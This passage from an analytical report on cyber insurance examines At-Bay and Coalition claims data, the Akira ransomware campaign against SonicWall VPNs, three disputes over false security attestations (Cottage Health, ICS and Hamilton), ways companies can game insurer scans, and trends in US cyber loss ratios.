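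Insurers and security companies also decide what to publish. Woods and Seymour were somewhat reassured that the industry studies favoured routine work, such as patching, that is hard to sell. That reassurance doesn't apply to all of the later findings, because At-Bay now recommends a monitoring service that it sells.

### Two insurers' accounts of 2025

At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 100,000 policy years (one policy in force for one year) since 2021. Coalition (2026) bases its latest claims report on more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries. Both companies scan their customers and sell mainly to small and midsize businesses, but they disagree on whether claims became more expensive.

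| In 2025 | At-Bay | Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Claim frequency | Up 7% | Up 3% |
| Average claim | $221,000, up 2% | $116,000, down 19% |
| Average ransomware claim | $508,000, up 16% | $262,000, down 19% |
| Ransomware victims that paid | 32% | 14% |
| Ransomware claims linked to the Akira group | Over 40% | 25% |

At-Bay's claim frequency was the highest it had recorded, but this is weak evidence that controls had stopped working. Ransomware and payment fraud were almost level with the year before. Much of the increase came from third-party liability claims, which rose by 70 per cent. About a third of these involved a California privacy law that lawyers now use to sue companies with tracking software on their websites. Backups and MFA would not prevent such a lawsuit.

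Average costs are less certain than they look. At-Bay's *2025 InsurSec Report* (2025) put the average claim for 2024 at $166,000. A year later At-Bay put it at $216,000, 30 per cent higher. At-Bay estimates what claims will eventually cost, so some revision is normal, but this one is much larger than the 2 per cent rise it reported for 2025. Coalition's 19 per cent fall could also shrink as lawsuits arrive.

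### How Akira overtook the rankings

Akira is a ransomware group that supplies its software to other criminals. In July 2025, attackers using that software began focusing on companies with devices made by SonicWall, whose firewalls include a VPN. At-Bay's ransomware claims rose by 53 per cent from the first half of the year to the second, while claims from all other groups combined hardly changed. The victim had a SonicWall device in 86 per cent of Akira attacks. In many of these attacks, the intruders started encrypting files within hours or minutes, rather than the days or weeks that intruders often take.

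An insurer could use this because an internet scan can often identify a VPN's make. Coalition's *Attackers Actively Targeting Critical Vulnerability in SonicWall SSL VPN* (2025) reports that security researchers published their findings on 1 August and Coalition notified affected policyholders on 5 August. Coalition advised companies to switch the VPN off, or at least restrict who could connect to it.

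Looking for missing patches would have been less effective, because attackers also got into some fully patched devices. SonicWall linked the attacks to a flaw first published in August 2024, and many of the incidents appeared to involve companies that had moved to a newer firewall and kept their old passwords. An outside scan may show which software version a device runs, but not whether anybody changed the passwords.

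The ranking of risky brands went out of date even faster. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2024* (2024) found that companies running their own Cisco or Citrix VPNs were 11 times as likely to suffer a direct ransomware attack in 2023. At-Bay's *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025) again ranked those two makers riskiest, with nearly 7 times the risk of companies with no detectable VPN. That ranking used claims up to March 2025 and came out on 28 October, about three months after the SonicWall campaign began. An insurer that priced by it would have charged Cisco and Citrix users the most while attackers were breaking in through SonicWall. A surcharge on SonicWall users might also have come too late, because At-Bay's Akira claims roughly halved between the third quarter and the fourth.

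The finding that self-managed VPNs raise risk lasted longer than the ranking of particular brands. *Next-gen firewalls, VPNs can increase security risks* reported that companies with any self-managed VPN were 3.7 times as likely to suffer ransomware, and SonicWall was already second in the October ranking, at 5.8 times. VPNs were the way in for 38 per cent of At-Bay's ransomware claims with a known entry point in 2023, 66 per cent in 2024 and 73 per cent in 2025. An insurer that treated every self-managed VPN as a risk would have done reasonably well in all three years, and could have used news about particular brands to decide which customers to warn each week.

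Attackers have also adapted to backups by demanding payment to suppress stolen data. A tested backup still prevents a long outage, but it doesn't get stolen data back. Claims Journal's *Cyber Claims Data Shows ‘New Economics’ of Cybercrime* (2026) reports that at Resilience, another cyber insurer, these demands grew from 49 per cent of extortion claims in the first half of 2025 to 65 per cent in the second. The size of the shift is unclear, because only 15 per cent of ransomware claims in Coalition's data involved theft alone. Those theft-only claims cost $205,000 on average, compared with $138,000 where attackers only encrypted files.

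At-Bay reports that 60 per cent of Akira's victims had a leading endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, but it doesn't report the share of all its customers that had one. Without that share, readers can't tell whether companies with leading EDR were more or less likely to become victims. If 80 per cent of all customers had it, companies without it were about 2.7 times as likely to become victims as companies with it. If only 40 per cent had it, the companies with it were more than twice as likely to become victims.

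At-Bay also found that the only Akira victims to avoid full encryption had managed detection and response (MDR), a service whose specialists watch a company's systems around the clock and intervene in attacks. MDR plausibly helped, since two thirds of the attacks came at night or on weekends, but the finding doesn't show how many victims had MDR and were encrypted anyway. At-Bay adds that none of its own MDR customers made an Akira claim in 2025. At Coalition's ransomware frequency of 0.32 per cent, with 40 per cent of cases due to Akira, 1,000 ordinary customers would make about 1.3 Akira claims a year. Even if MDR did nothing, a group of that size would by chance have no Akira claims in more than one year in four.

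### Whether alerts prevent claims

Warning customers about flaws that scans find before criminals do should prevent some losses. The 65 per cent fall in ransomware claims that Woods and Wolff repeat appears to come from Corvus, one of the technology-based insurers. According to Intelligent Insurer's *Ransomware claims reduced by 65% with automated RDP risk detection*, Corvus credited an improved scan for exposed remote desktop software. Comparing claims before and after a change cannot separate its effect from other events at the time, such as a lull in attacks or stricter selection of new customers.

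Corvus later reported that its alerts and advice reduced the frequency and cost of breaches by up to 20 per cent. Insurance Business' *Cyber insureds 'getting pulled in a lot of directions'* clarifies that clients who engaged with the service were 20 per cent less likely to have a cyberattack. Corvus now belongs to the insurer Travelers, and its customer help pages call the service "proven to reduce risk".

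Customers who answer their insurer's emails probably differ from those who don't. Pain and Romanosky cite a survey in which nearly a third of respondents didn't know whether their policy included free security services, or were unaware of them. Suppose an insurer sends 1,000 customers an alert that has no effect on their risk. Half are well run, with a 2 per cent chance of a claim, and half are badly run, with a 4 per cent chance. If 80 per cent of the well-run companies respond and 40 per cent of the badly run ones do, the responders will have a claim rate of 2.7 per cent and the rest 3.5 per cent, so the alert will appear to cut claims by 24 per cent.

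Corvus also cut the retention by 25 per cent for policyholders who used its tools. If this incentive attracts less careful companies, it could reduce the difference between responders and others. The lower retention also makes smaller losses worth claiming for, so an insurer comparing the two groups would have to count incidents the same way in both.

Coalition describes its combination of insurance and security services as "proven to help businesses" and notes that 64 per cent of closed claims in 2025 left the policyholder with no out-of-pocket loss. That figure doesn't show that alerts prevented any attacks, since it may reflect generous cover or good claims handling.

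The clearest test would be a randomised trial. The insurer would find customers with the same flaw, randomly assign them to get either the usual notice or more help, and then compare all the companies in each group, including those that ignored the message. Leaving out the ones that didn't respond would bring back the original problem. Woods and Seymour found no such trial among their 18 studies.

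At Coalition's overall claim frequency of 1.54 per cent, such a trial would need about 45,000 policyholders to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent reduction in claims within a year. Detecting the same reduction in ransomware claims alone would take about 220,000. Companies with a known flaw have more claims, so a trial limited to them could be smaller. Several insurers could also pool their results.

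An insurer would need to warn every customer about a flaw that criminals are already using, but it could send everyone the standard email and choose at random who also gets a phone call or a technician's help. That would measure the value of the extra help, which is the expensive part of the service. If the insurer cannot reach everyone on the first day, it could call customers in random order and compare attack rates between those already called and those still waiting.

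## Documented cases of false, partial and staged security evidence

Most of what insurers know about the link between controls and claims rests on forms that nobody checked. How far an insurer can trust those forms depends on how often and why the answers are wrong. Insurers tend to discover wrong answers only when they investigate a large claim, and many disputes over such claims end in settlements that reveal little. Three disputes that left a reasonably full public record involve a hospital group in California, a manufacturer in Illinois and the city of Hamilton, Ontario.

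### Ten yeses from Cottage Health

Cottage Health runs hospitals in and around Santa Barbara. In 2013 it had a cyber policy with a $10 million limit from Columbia Casualty, a subsidiary of the insurer CNA. The application included a "Risk Control Self Assessment". Columbia Casualty's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016) quotes ten of Cottage's answers, all of them yes. Cottage said it checked for security patches every week and installed them within 30 days, replaced factory default settings, and reassessed its risks at least once a year. It also said it audited every outside company holding its sensitive data each year and made sure each could afford to pay for a breach.

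Cottage's policy with Columbia began on 1 October 2013. Patients later alleged in a class action that between 8 October and 2 December anyone on the internet could read roughly 32,500 medical records. Columbia paid $4.125 million to settle the lawsuit, more than $168,000 in defence costs and more than $860,000 to respond to the breach. It reserved the right to reclaim the money, then sued Cottage for it.

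According to Columbia, a file server had allowed anonymous access since its operating system was installed, which let the records appear in Google's search results. Some of Cottage's software was so old that patches no longer existed, and Cottage had no tool to scan its systems for flaws. The supplier involved in the breach had neither the assets nor the insurance to contribute to the settlement.

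These are one side's allegations. California Healthline's *Liability Insurer Moves To Recoup $4.13M in Claims Paid* gives another account, that a supplier had removed the protections on the records without telling the hospital. The federal health regulator also attributed the breach to a contractor's removal of protections, according to Nixon Peabody's *Final OCR settlement of 2018 nets $3 million penalty* (2019). Cottage's answer about default settings could have been true when it applied if the contractor removed the protections around 8 October, a week after the policy began, but it was false if the server had been open since its installation.

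Regulators later supported part of Columbia's case. The federal regulator determined that Cottage had not carried out a thorough and accurate risk assessment. Cottage paid $3 million to settle what *OCR concludes all time record year for HIPAA enforcement* (2019) calls "potential violations". But that investigation also covered a second breach in 2015, and on the form Cottage had only to state whether it reassessed its risks yearly, which even a careless yearly review would satisfy. California's attorney general, like Columbia, alleged outdated software, late patches and unchanged default settings. HIPAA Journal reports that Cottage settled that case for $2 million.

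A federal court dismissed the insurer's own case in July 2015 because the policy required the two sides to try mediation or arbitration first. The ruling did not address the clause on security practices at the centre of the dispute (Business Insurance, 2015). Mediation failed, and in May 2016 Columbia sued again, now asking for rescission as well. A judge paused the second suit because of a parallel case in state court, where a trial was due in autumn 2017. In September 2017, Columbia was still appealing against the pause (Mealey's, *Insurer court erred in abdicating its duty to exercise and retain jurisdiction*, 2017). It is unclear how the dispute ended, and no public ruling seems to have decided whether the ten answers were true.

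### MFA on the firewall

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer with 150 employees, applied to the insurer Travelers for a cyber policy in early 2022. Its chief executive and the person responsible for its network security signed a statement that the company used MFA for administrative or privileged access, meaning access through accounts that can change settings and reach other systems (Insurance Journal, *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use*, 2022). The policy, which Reed Smith (2022) puts at $1 million, began on 4 April, and ransomware hit the company in May.

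Travelers alleged that ICS had MFA on its firewall but "did not use MFA to protect any other digital assets", including the server the attackers reached. Travelers refused the claim and sued for rescission on 6 July.

When it applied, ICS told Travelers that it had suffered an earlier ransomware attack, in December 2020, and had since improved its security. The hackers in that attack used an administrator's username and password. MFA on administrators' accounts is the obvious defence against a repeat, so Travelers had a particular reason to test ICS's answer about MFA. There is no mention of such a test in the published reports of the case.

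The two sides settled within two months. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that they asked the court to declare the policy void from the start, with no cover for any past or future claim, and that each paid its own costs. The court's order of 30 August was based on that agreement, according to National Law Review. So no judge decided what MFA the company had or what its officers knew when they signed. The company's consent makes the central allegation more credible, but a small manufacturer might also give up a $1 million policy because it cannot afford the court case.

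### Hamilton's unfinished rollout

On 25 February 2024, ransomware disabled about 80 per cent of the city of Hamilton's network. The city refused to pay a ransom of about C$18.5 million and restored most systems from backups. By the end of June 2025 it had spent C$18.3 million. Global News' *Ontario city facing full $18.3M cyberattack bill after insurer denies claim* (2025) reports that the insurer refused the claim because the city's policy excluded any loss whose root cause was a lack of multi-factor authentication.

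The insurer's refusal accounts for less of Hamilton's bill than the headlines implied. CHCH's *Councillors seek answers after Hamilton denied insurance claim for 2024 cyberattack* reports a $5 million claim, so taxpayers would have paid about $13 million even if the insurer had paid in full.

The facts are better established than in the two American cases because the city accepted them. The city hired lawyers to review the refusal, and they agreed with the insurer, according to Hamilton Independent's *Hamilton cyberattack insurance claim denied due to policy exclusion*. The city did not sue, and it renewed its cyber cover after improving its controls.

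No public account suggests that Hamilton lied on a form. The insurer had asked for MFA in late 2022. Councillor Brad Clark said the city had "full knowledge" in 2023 that it did not comply, though councillors had not been told. Staff began the rollout in January 2024, and some departments had MFA when the attack came the next month. Hamilton's auditor general later found that a 2021 audit had already warned of critical weaknesses, but the audit could reduce risk only if the city acted on it. Hamilton Independent's *Recommendations from 2021 remained largely unimplemented* reports that the auditor blamed the lack of progress on too few staff, frequent changes of leadership and a lack of institutional support.

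### Four ways an attestation can be wrong

A signed answer can be a lie, an honest mistake, true but too narrow, or true when signed but not later. Each of these calls for a different check, but an insurer that discovers a missing control after an attack may not be able to tell which one happened.

| What went wrong | Example | What would reveal it before a loss |
|---|---|---|
| A lie | An officer states that the company uses MFA, knowing that it doesn't | Almost any test of the control |
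| An honest mistake | An officer relies on a list that omits 50 of the company's computers | Comparing the list with a separate inventory |
| A true answer with a narrow scope | "We use MFA", on one system | Asking which systems and accounts have it |
| A lapse | A contractor switches off a protection after the officer signs | Checking again during the year |

Honest mistakes are easy to make because security software usually reports only on the machines where it is installed. *Rebuilding trust in cyber insurance*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of Panaseer, argues that such tools often cannot detect where a control is missing. Panaseer sells software to solve this problem, but the point is sound. If a company owns 1,000 computers and its security console lists 950, all protected, an officer who relies on the console will report complete coverage.

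The ICS case looks most like an answer with a narrow scope. Logging in to manage a firewall is a form of administrative access, so somebody at the company may have answered yes while thinking only of the firewall. The answer could equally have been a lie. A form that asked how many administrator accounts the company had and how many of them used MFA would have left much less room for a narrow reading or a lie.

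Cottage's answer about default settings was either false from the start or a lapse, depending on whose account of the server is right. Hamilton fits none of the four well, because its published records don't include the application. The city knew it lacked the control, and the insurer had apparently written the policy to allow for that possibility. Hamilton's mayor said the missing protection was something "more deep within the organization", not the code on a phone. Employees who typed in a phone code every morning could have believed that the city had MFA.

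### What rescission requires

The test for rescission depends on the law that governs the policy, but Columbia's complaint sets out the usual elements. The application must contain a false statement or omission, and the insurer must have relied on it. The insurer must also show that it would have refused the policy or offered different terms had it known the truth. If a court grants rescission, the insurer returns the premium and owes nothing on any claim.

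Under some policies, a company can lose its cover over an honest mistake, because the insurer does not have to prove a lie. Cottage's policy was void if a false statement was meant to deceive, or if it "materially affects" the insurer's decision or the risk it took on. Columbia accordingly alleged that Cottage had answered "negligently or with intent to deceive", and Travelers also argued that the false statement was material. The Cottage form also had the applicant declare that its answers were true "after inquiry", which left little excuse for an officer who had not asked around.

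Nor did the wording require the false answer to have caused the loss. A wrong answer about patching could in principle void a claim for a stolen laptop. This makes longer forms more dangerous for applicants. Suppose that each answer has a 5 per cent chance of being materially wrong, independently of the others:

chance of at least one wrong answer = 1 − 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of questions

That gives 40 per cent for ten questions, 72 per cent for 25 and 92 per cent for 50. The longer forms that insurers introduced after the ransomware losses therefore gave them both more information and more grounds for refusing to pay.

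An insurer cannot rescind a policy because a control lapsed after the application, since a statement that was true when the applicant made it is not a misrepresentation. The insurer needs a clause about what the company does later. Cottage's policy excluded any loss involving a failure to "continuously implement" the controls described in the application, with exceptions for staff who bypassed a control through negligence or without permission. Columbia invoked this clause alongside rescission, so it could have won even if every answer had been true in September 2013. Hamilton's narrower exclusion applied only where missing MFA was the root cause, and the rest of the policy stayed in force.

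A duty to maintain security continuously is hard to define. Joshua Gold, a lawyer quoted in Law360's *4 Key Cybersecurity Insurance Cases To Watch* (2017), warned that a measure considered sound 18 months ago may now be outdated. A company could keep every promise on its form and still fall behind attackers. It could also technically break a promise by replacing an old control with a better one. Cottage's policy addressed the second problem by allowing replacements that were at least as effective.

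### Punishing false answers or checking them

The threat of losing cover gives an officer a reason to answer carefully and costs the insurer almost nothing. It also applies to practices that software cannot easily measure, such as whether a hospital audits its suppliers. But the threat is weaker than it looks, because the company is penalized only if it makes a claim and the insurer then discovers the false answer.

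Suppose that MFA on every system would cost a company $40,000 a year. Without it, the company has a 4 per cent chance each year of a $250,000 claim, and the insurer would discover the false answer in half of such cases:

expected cost of a false yes = 0.04 × 0.5 × $250,000 = $5,000 a year

Even if discovery were certain, this would rise only to $10,000. On these invented figures, a dishonest company would rather lie than install MFA, unless its officers feared prosecution or uninsured losses. If the insurer tested for MFA before issuing the policy, the company could not get the policy without it.

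The threat of rescission does even less to prevent honest mistakes, because a company that believes its answer has no reason to change anything. An early check would let the company fix the problem before an attack. Rescission moves the cost of the attack from the insurer to the company, or to the company's victims if it cannot pay them.

The threat of an uninsured loss did not make Hamilton act quickly. The city's policy named multi-factor authentication (MFA), the insurer had asked for it, and staff knew it was missing, but the city still took more than a year to begin the rollout. The people responsible for the work would not personally bear the loss, and the councillors who answered to taxpayers apparently didn't know about the risk. When asked who had decided against MFA in 2022 and 2023, the city manager said that no individual had, because the project was already in progress.

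An insurer that can easily rescind policies has less reason to pay for checks in advance. Suppose 100 companies each pay a $10,000 premium and all give the same false answer. If four of them each have a $250,000 claim and the insurer pays, the claims use up all $1 million of premiums. If the insurer rescinds those four policies instead, it returns $40,000 and keeps $960,000 from the other companies, whose answers it never examines.

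Several things limit this temptation. An insurer that rescinds a policy faces a lawsuit if the customer resists. By autumn 2017, Columbia had spent more than two years in and out of court and had not recovered its money through a judgment. Customers and brokers may also avoid an insurer known for looking for excuses not to pay. Lawton (2022), in *Cyber Insurers Clamp Down on Clients' Self-Attestations*, suggested that the ICS case might change how underwriters treat unverified answers.

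Different technical checks would have helped in each case. If Columbia is right about Cottage's server, an outside scan before the policy began could have found that it was open to anyone. If the contractor's change caused the exposure, only a repeat scan in October or November would have found it. Outsiders probably could not have seen whether ICS administrators needed MFA to log in to an internal server, so Travelers would have needed internal data or a demonstration. Hamilton's insurer already seems to have known enough to demand MFA. It could have set a deadline and asked for proof of progress instead of relying on an exclusion.

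### Staging the technical evidence

A company can also make its security look better in measurements than it is, as the theory of gaming predicts. The studies of scores and claims described earlier don't measure how often companies do this, so it is hard to say how much any of the following methods distorts insurers' data. Most of these methods also have innocent uses.

The simplest method is to dispute which systems belong to the company. Scanning firms make real mistakes about ownership, so they need to accept corrections, but a company has a reason to report only the mistakes that hurt it. Suppose a scan wrongly attributes five faulty servers to a company and misses five that the company does own. The errors cancel out in the total. If the company has the other owner's servers removed from its record and stays silent about its own, the record will show no faulty servers, even though everything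 the company told the scanning firm was true.

A company can also block the scanner. Scans that always come from the same internet addresses are easy to recognise, and a firewall can refuse those addresses while still answering everyone else. Some security teams routinely block all scanners, so a blocked scan does not prove bad faith. The insurer would be wrong to count an unanswered scan as clean. It could instead treat the result as missing, scan from different addresses, or ask the applicant for access.

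Fixing only what counts towards the score is harder to detect, because the repairs are real. A company may renew an expired certificate but leave its backups untested. An insurer could look for this by comparing companies whose scores jumped with companies that had held the same high scores for years. If the improved companies have more claims, part of their improvement was probably cosmetic.

The timing of a scan can also mislead insurers. A company that exposes a remote login page for 48 weeks of the year and closes it for the four weeks around renewal will pass every renewal scan. Monthly scans would find the page open in about 11 months out of 12. Many companies do their security work shortly before renewal simply because the insurer's questions remind them to, and that work reduces risk if it lasts. The insurer can check whether it lasted by scanning again two months later.

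Audit reports raise a different difficulty, because the audited company has a large say in what the auditor examines. Customers often ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) shows the typical division of labour. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, described its own systems, selected the applicable criteria, stated its controls and identified the risks they were meant to address. The auditor then gave an opinion on the description and on whether the controls were suitably designed. This implies nothing improper about METR, but it means that auditors may have examined very different things at two companies with equally clean reports.

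A Type 1 report also covers only the design of controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. An applicant with either type could answer yes to "Do you have a SOC 2 report?", and the report might cover one product but not the office network where ransomware would do the most damage.

The company also usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who finds too many problems risks losing the client to a more lenient one. Insurers could remove that pressure by hiring the examiner themselves, as AIG did for its larger applicants in 2001, but they would have to pay for it. A cheaper option is to record who wrote each report and check whether that auditor's clients later make more claims than similar customers. If 500 similar customers would normally make 10 claims a year and the 500 with reports from one auditor make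 20, chance alone would produce a total that high only about once in 300 years.

### Claims that close without payment

The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* from NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, shows that insurers closed 28,555 cyber claims without payment in 2024 and 9,941 with payment. The unpaid share, 74 per cent, does not show how often false answers cost companies their cover. It is not a refusal rate, and the split by type of policy helps to explain why.

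| Type of policy | Closed with payment | Closed without payment | Share without payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 8,838 | 16,422 | 65% |
| Excess | 514 | 10,802 | 95% |
| Endorsement (cyber cover added to another policy) | 589 | 1,331 | 69% |
| All | 9,941 | 28,555 | 74% |

Excess policies pay only once a loss has used up the limits of the policies beneath them. A large company may have several, and will notify every insurer after an attack because nobody yet knows how large the loss will be. Suppose a company has a primary policy for $5 million and two excess policies above it, and has an insured loss of $2 million. The primary insurer pays and the other two close their files. The company has received everything it was owed, but two of the three claims count as closed without payment.

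Primary claims can also close without payment when there is no dispute. The loss may be smaller than the retention, or the company may report a suspicious event as a precaution and find that nothing happened. Cottage notified Columbia of its breach in December 2013, before any patient had demanded damages. If nobody had sued and the response had cost nothing, that claim would have closed unpaid too.

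The 74 per cent is therefore an upper limit on outright refusals among closed claims. The true share could be far lower, but NAIC breaks its figures down by type of policy, not by the reason a claim closed. The figures also miss some disputes, because a claim that the insurer pays only in part counts as paid. Cottage's claim might count as paid too, although Columbia went to court to recover all of its money.

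## What market loss ratios show and cannot show

Insurers tightened their checks in 2021. The market's loss ratio fell sharply the following year, then rose in 2024 and 2025. Changes in price are enough to explain most of both movements, so the loss ratio is weak evidence that technical checking worked for a while and then failed.

### The American record since 2015

American insurers have reported their cyber business separately to state regulators since 2015. Aon calculated the ratios up to 2022 from those reports. The 2023 figure is an average for the 20 largest groups, weighted by premium. The ratios for 2024 and 2025 come from the NAIC and from AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength.

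| Year | Loss ratio | Premiums | Policies in force | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 41.5% | – | – | – |
| 2016 | 47.6% | $1.35bn | 2.11m | $640 |
| 2017 | 32.4% | $1.84bn | 2.60m | $707 |
| 2018 | at least 32.4% | – | 3.00m | – |
| 2019 | 44.9% | $2.25bn | 3.31m | $680 |
| 2020 | 67.0% | $2.75bn | 4.02m | $685 |
| 2021 | 66% | $4.83bn | 3.75m | $1,288 |
| 2022 | 45% | $7.26bn | 3.91m | $1,856 |
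| 2023 | about 43% | $7.25bn | 4.37m | $1,659 |
| 2024 | 48.7% | $7.08bn | 4.37m | $1,621 |
| 2025 | 53.0% | $7.46bn | 5.84m | $1,277 |

These ratios all appear to include defence costs. Actuarial Review's *Cyber Challenges* describes Aon's measure that way. It also treats 2017 as the low point, so the 2017 ratio is the lower limit for 2018. Intelligent Insurer's *Claims and legal costs eat into US cyber insurer profitability* (2026) reports the same 53 per cent for 2025 from Fitch, a credit-rating agency, and says the figure covers claims and legal costs.

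Small differences in loss ratios between years mean little, because estimates for the same year also differ. For 2024, Fitch calculated 47 per cent and the American Academy of Actuaries gives 49 per cent. The early figures are even rougher. Aon first put the 2016 ratio at 57.7 per cent, according to Carrier Management (2017), ten points above its later figure. For 2015, Insurance Journal reported that Fitch calculated 65.2 per cent for policies that covered only cyber risks, while Aon's figure for all cyber cover was 41.5 per cent.

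In 2024, NAIC also changed its reporting form, dropping identity theft cover and sorting policies into primary, excess and endorsement instead of just stand-alone and package. The ratios leave out foreign insurers, which wrote about a fifth of American cyber premiums in 2025.

Insurers can have a low loss ratio without careful underwriting. The lowest ratio came in 2017, when insurers asked little about security. Aon described that year as unprecedented for ransomware. Claims Journal (2018) reports that the average claim fell from about $91,000 to $57,000 that year, partly because many ransomware claims were small and partly because more customers bought cyber cover as part of a package.

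### Price rises after 2021

The loss ratio jumped in 2020 because claims became more expensive. Insurers received 5.62 claims per 1,000 policies, almost the same as in 2019, but ransomware raised the average cost of a claim (Carrier Management (2021)). Prices had not yet risen much. The average policy cost only 0.38 per cent more than the year before (NAIC (2021)).

Insurers then raised prices steeply. Aon (2022) reported that in December 2021 its clients paid 137.3 per cent more than a year earlier for cyber cover and cover for professional errors. Across the market, the average premium per policy rose by 44 per cent between 2021 and 2022. If claims had cost exactly as much per policy as before, that rise alone would have lowered the ratio almost as far as it fell:

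ratio from the price rise alone = 66 ÷ (1,856 ÷ 1,288) = 66 ÷ 1.44 = 46 per cent

The actual ratio was 45 per cent, which leaves almost none of the fall to attribute to safer customers. This calculation is rough because insurers count each premium gradually over the policy's year, so a policy sold in December 2021 affects the 2022 ratio much more than the 2021 one. If half of each year's premiums count towards the following year, the price rise alone would have brought the ratio down to about 41 per cent. On that basis, the cost of claims per policy rose by about 10 per cent in 2022.

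Fewer attacks probably helped too. AM Best credited the better 2022 results to continued price rises, tighter underwriting and less ransomware, but did not separate their effects. Aon found that claims became less frequent while their average cost kept rising, according to *US Cyber Insurers' Performance Improved in 2022 Amid Favorable Trends*. Fitch saw only a "modest tempering" of ransomware and warned that it might not last (ProgramBusiness' *U.S. Cyber Premiums Soared 51% to $7.2B in 2022*).

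Insurers also covered less. NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024) says they raised deductibles and added sublimits, which are lower caps on particular kinds of loss. Suppose an insurer raises a customer's deductible from $25,000 to $100,000. It now pays $200,000 instead of $275,000 on a $300,000 ransomware loss, and nothing on a $90,000 loss. Both claim frequency and claims costs can therefore fall without any company becoming more secure.

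The new checks may still have helped. Claims per policy might have risen much faster without them, and there is no group of unchecked companies to compare against. It is mildly encouraging that the market's loss ratio stayed near 43 per cent in 2023 even as claims from larger companies grew. Coalition figures cited by NAIC show that claims from companies with revenue above $100 million became 20 per cent more frequent and 72 per cent more expensive than in late 2022. But insurers were still earning premiums set at the peak of the market, so high prices could have offset the extra losses.

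### Price cuts and lawsuits in 2024 and 2025

Prices have since fallen for years, though the indices differ on when the decline began. *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (Hemenway, 2026) reports AM Best's count of eight consecutive quarters of cuts up to March 2026, which puts the first cut in spring 2024. The actuaries' academy dates the first cut to late 2022, when the average premium per policy also peaked.

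If an insurer with a ratio of 60 per cent cuts its prices by a fifth and its claims stay the same:

new loss ratio = 60 ÷ 0.80 = 75 per cent

In the earlier worked example, companies that gamed the scan raised the loss ratio among companies that passed it from 60 to 74 per cent. Someone who saw only the ratio could not tell whether companies had gamed the scan or the insurer had cut its prices. The insurer could tell, because gaming raises the number of claims per company among those that pass, while a price cut does not change it.

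The price cuts were large enough to account for the whole rise in the loss ratio. NAIC cites an estimate from the broker Howden that global cyber prices had fallen by 22 per cent from their peak in mid-2022. A cut of that size would on its own raise the 2023 ratio from 43 per cent to 55 per cent, slightly above the ratio insurers reported for 2025. As in 2022, little of the change remains to be explained by a change in customers' security.

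The number of claims rose, and price cannot explain that. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) reports that American insurers received 56,323 claims in 2025, 20 per cent more than in 2024. The count had already grown by almost 40 per cent in 2024, although the number of policies did not grow. The new form may have changed what insurers count. The average claim also seems to have become smaller. Dividing estimated losses by the number of claims gives about $93,000 for 2023, $73,000 for 2024 and $70,000 for 2025, so many of the additional claims were probably small or precautionary.

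Lawsuits account for part of the growth. AM Best found that third-party claims rose by 30 per cent in 2025. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) reports that law firms now collect data on breaches and sometimes contact the people affected before the breached company does. Checking backups and logins reduces these claims only if it prevents the breach.

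The average also combines opposite trends in claim size among large and smaller companies. Chubb, the largest American cyber insurer, received about 15 claims per 100 policies from companies with revenue of $1 billion or more in 2024 and about 10 in 2025, as one would expect if security had improved. But the average claim doubled from about $2.2 million to $4.4 million, so the cost per 100 policies rose by a third, from $33 million to $44 million. Chubb's explanation, quoted in Insurance Journal, includes higher business interruption costs and more expensive lawsuits over data breaches and privacy. Among small and midsize companies, the average claim fell from $215,000 to $142,000.

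Large companies with sophisticated security are also increasingly insuring themselves through captives, which are insurers they own, according to an AM Best analyst quoted in *AM Best reports split in US cyber insurance market* (Mixides, 2026). Regulators' figures don't include captives, so if the companies that switch are safer than those that stay, the loss ratio rises even though nobody's security has deteriorated.

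A single insurer can also distort the total. Starr, the tenth-largest group, reported a loss ratio of 0 per cent in 2023 and 96 per cent in 2024. The loss ratio of the 20 largest groups together rose from about 43 to 51 per cent between those years. Without Starr, it rose from about 45 to 48.5 per cent. Starr therefore accounted for more than half of the increase, with less than 4 per cent of the market.

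### At-Bay, Beazley and their competitors

Comparing insurers in the same year avoids some of these problems, since they all face the same criminals and roughly the same price cycle. At-Bay is the obvious test case because it builds its business on scans and reports its results as a separate group. Its loss ratio was above the market's in both years for which NAIC lists it among the largest groups.

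| Loss ratio, defence costs included | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-Bay | not in the top 20 | 55.8% | 73% |
| Beazley | 18.3% | 9.2% | 16% |
| Starr | 0% | 96.3% | under 4% |
| Berkshire Hathaway | 47.1% | 85.7% | 88% |
| QBE | not in the top 20 | 89.3% | 74% |
| Whole market | about 43% | 48.7% | 53.0% |

At-Bay's figures count against the claim that scans give an insurer a large advantage in choosing customers and that the insurer keeps this advantage as profit. If both were true, its loss ratio should be clearly below average, but At-Bay's 73 per cent is not unusual for an American cyber insurer. Seven of the 20 largest groups had a higher ratio in 2024. In 2020, a quarter of all cyber insurers had ratios above 76.7 per cent, according to Actuarial Review.

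In theory, better checks need not lower the loss ratio either. In the earlier example, the insurer aimed for 60 per cent with or without the scan, and safe companies benefited through lower premiums. An insurer that competes this way could have safer customers than its rivals but the same or a higher loss ratio.

The ratio also varies by type of policy. In 2025 it was 57 per cent on primary policies, 52 per cent on excess policies and 19 per cent on endorsements, so an insurer that sells many small endorsements will look better than one that sells mainly primary cover. Hartford, which has more cyber policies than any other group, reported a ratio of about 11 per cent in both 2023 and 2024. For a primary insurer such as At-Bay, which sells to small and midsize businesses, 57 per cent is the fairer benchmark. Using it narrows At-Bay's gap in 2025 from 20 points to 16.

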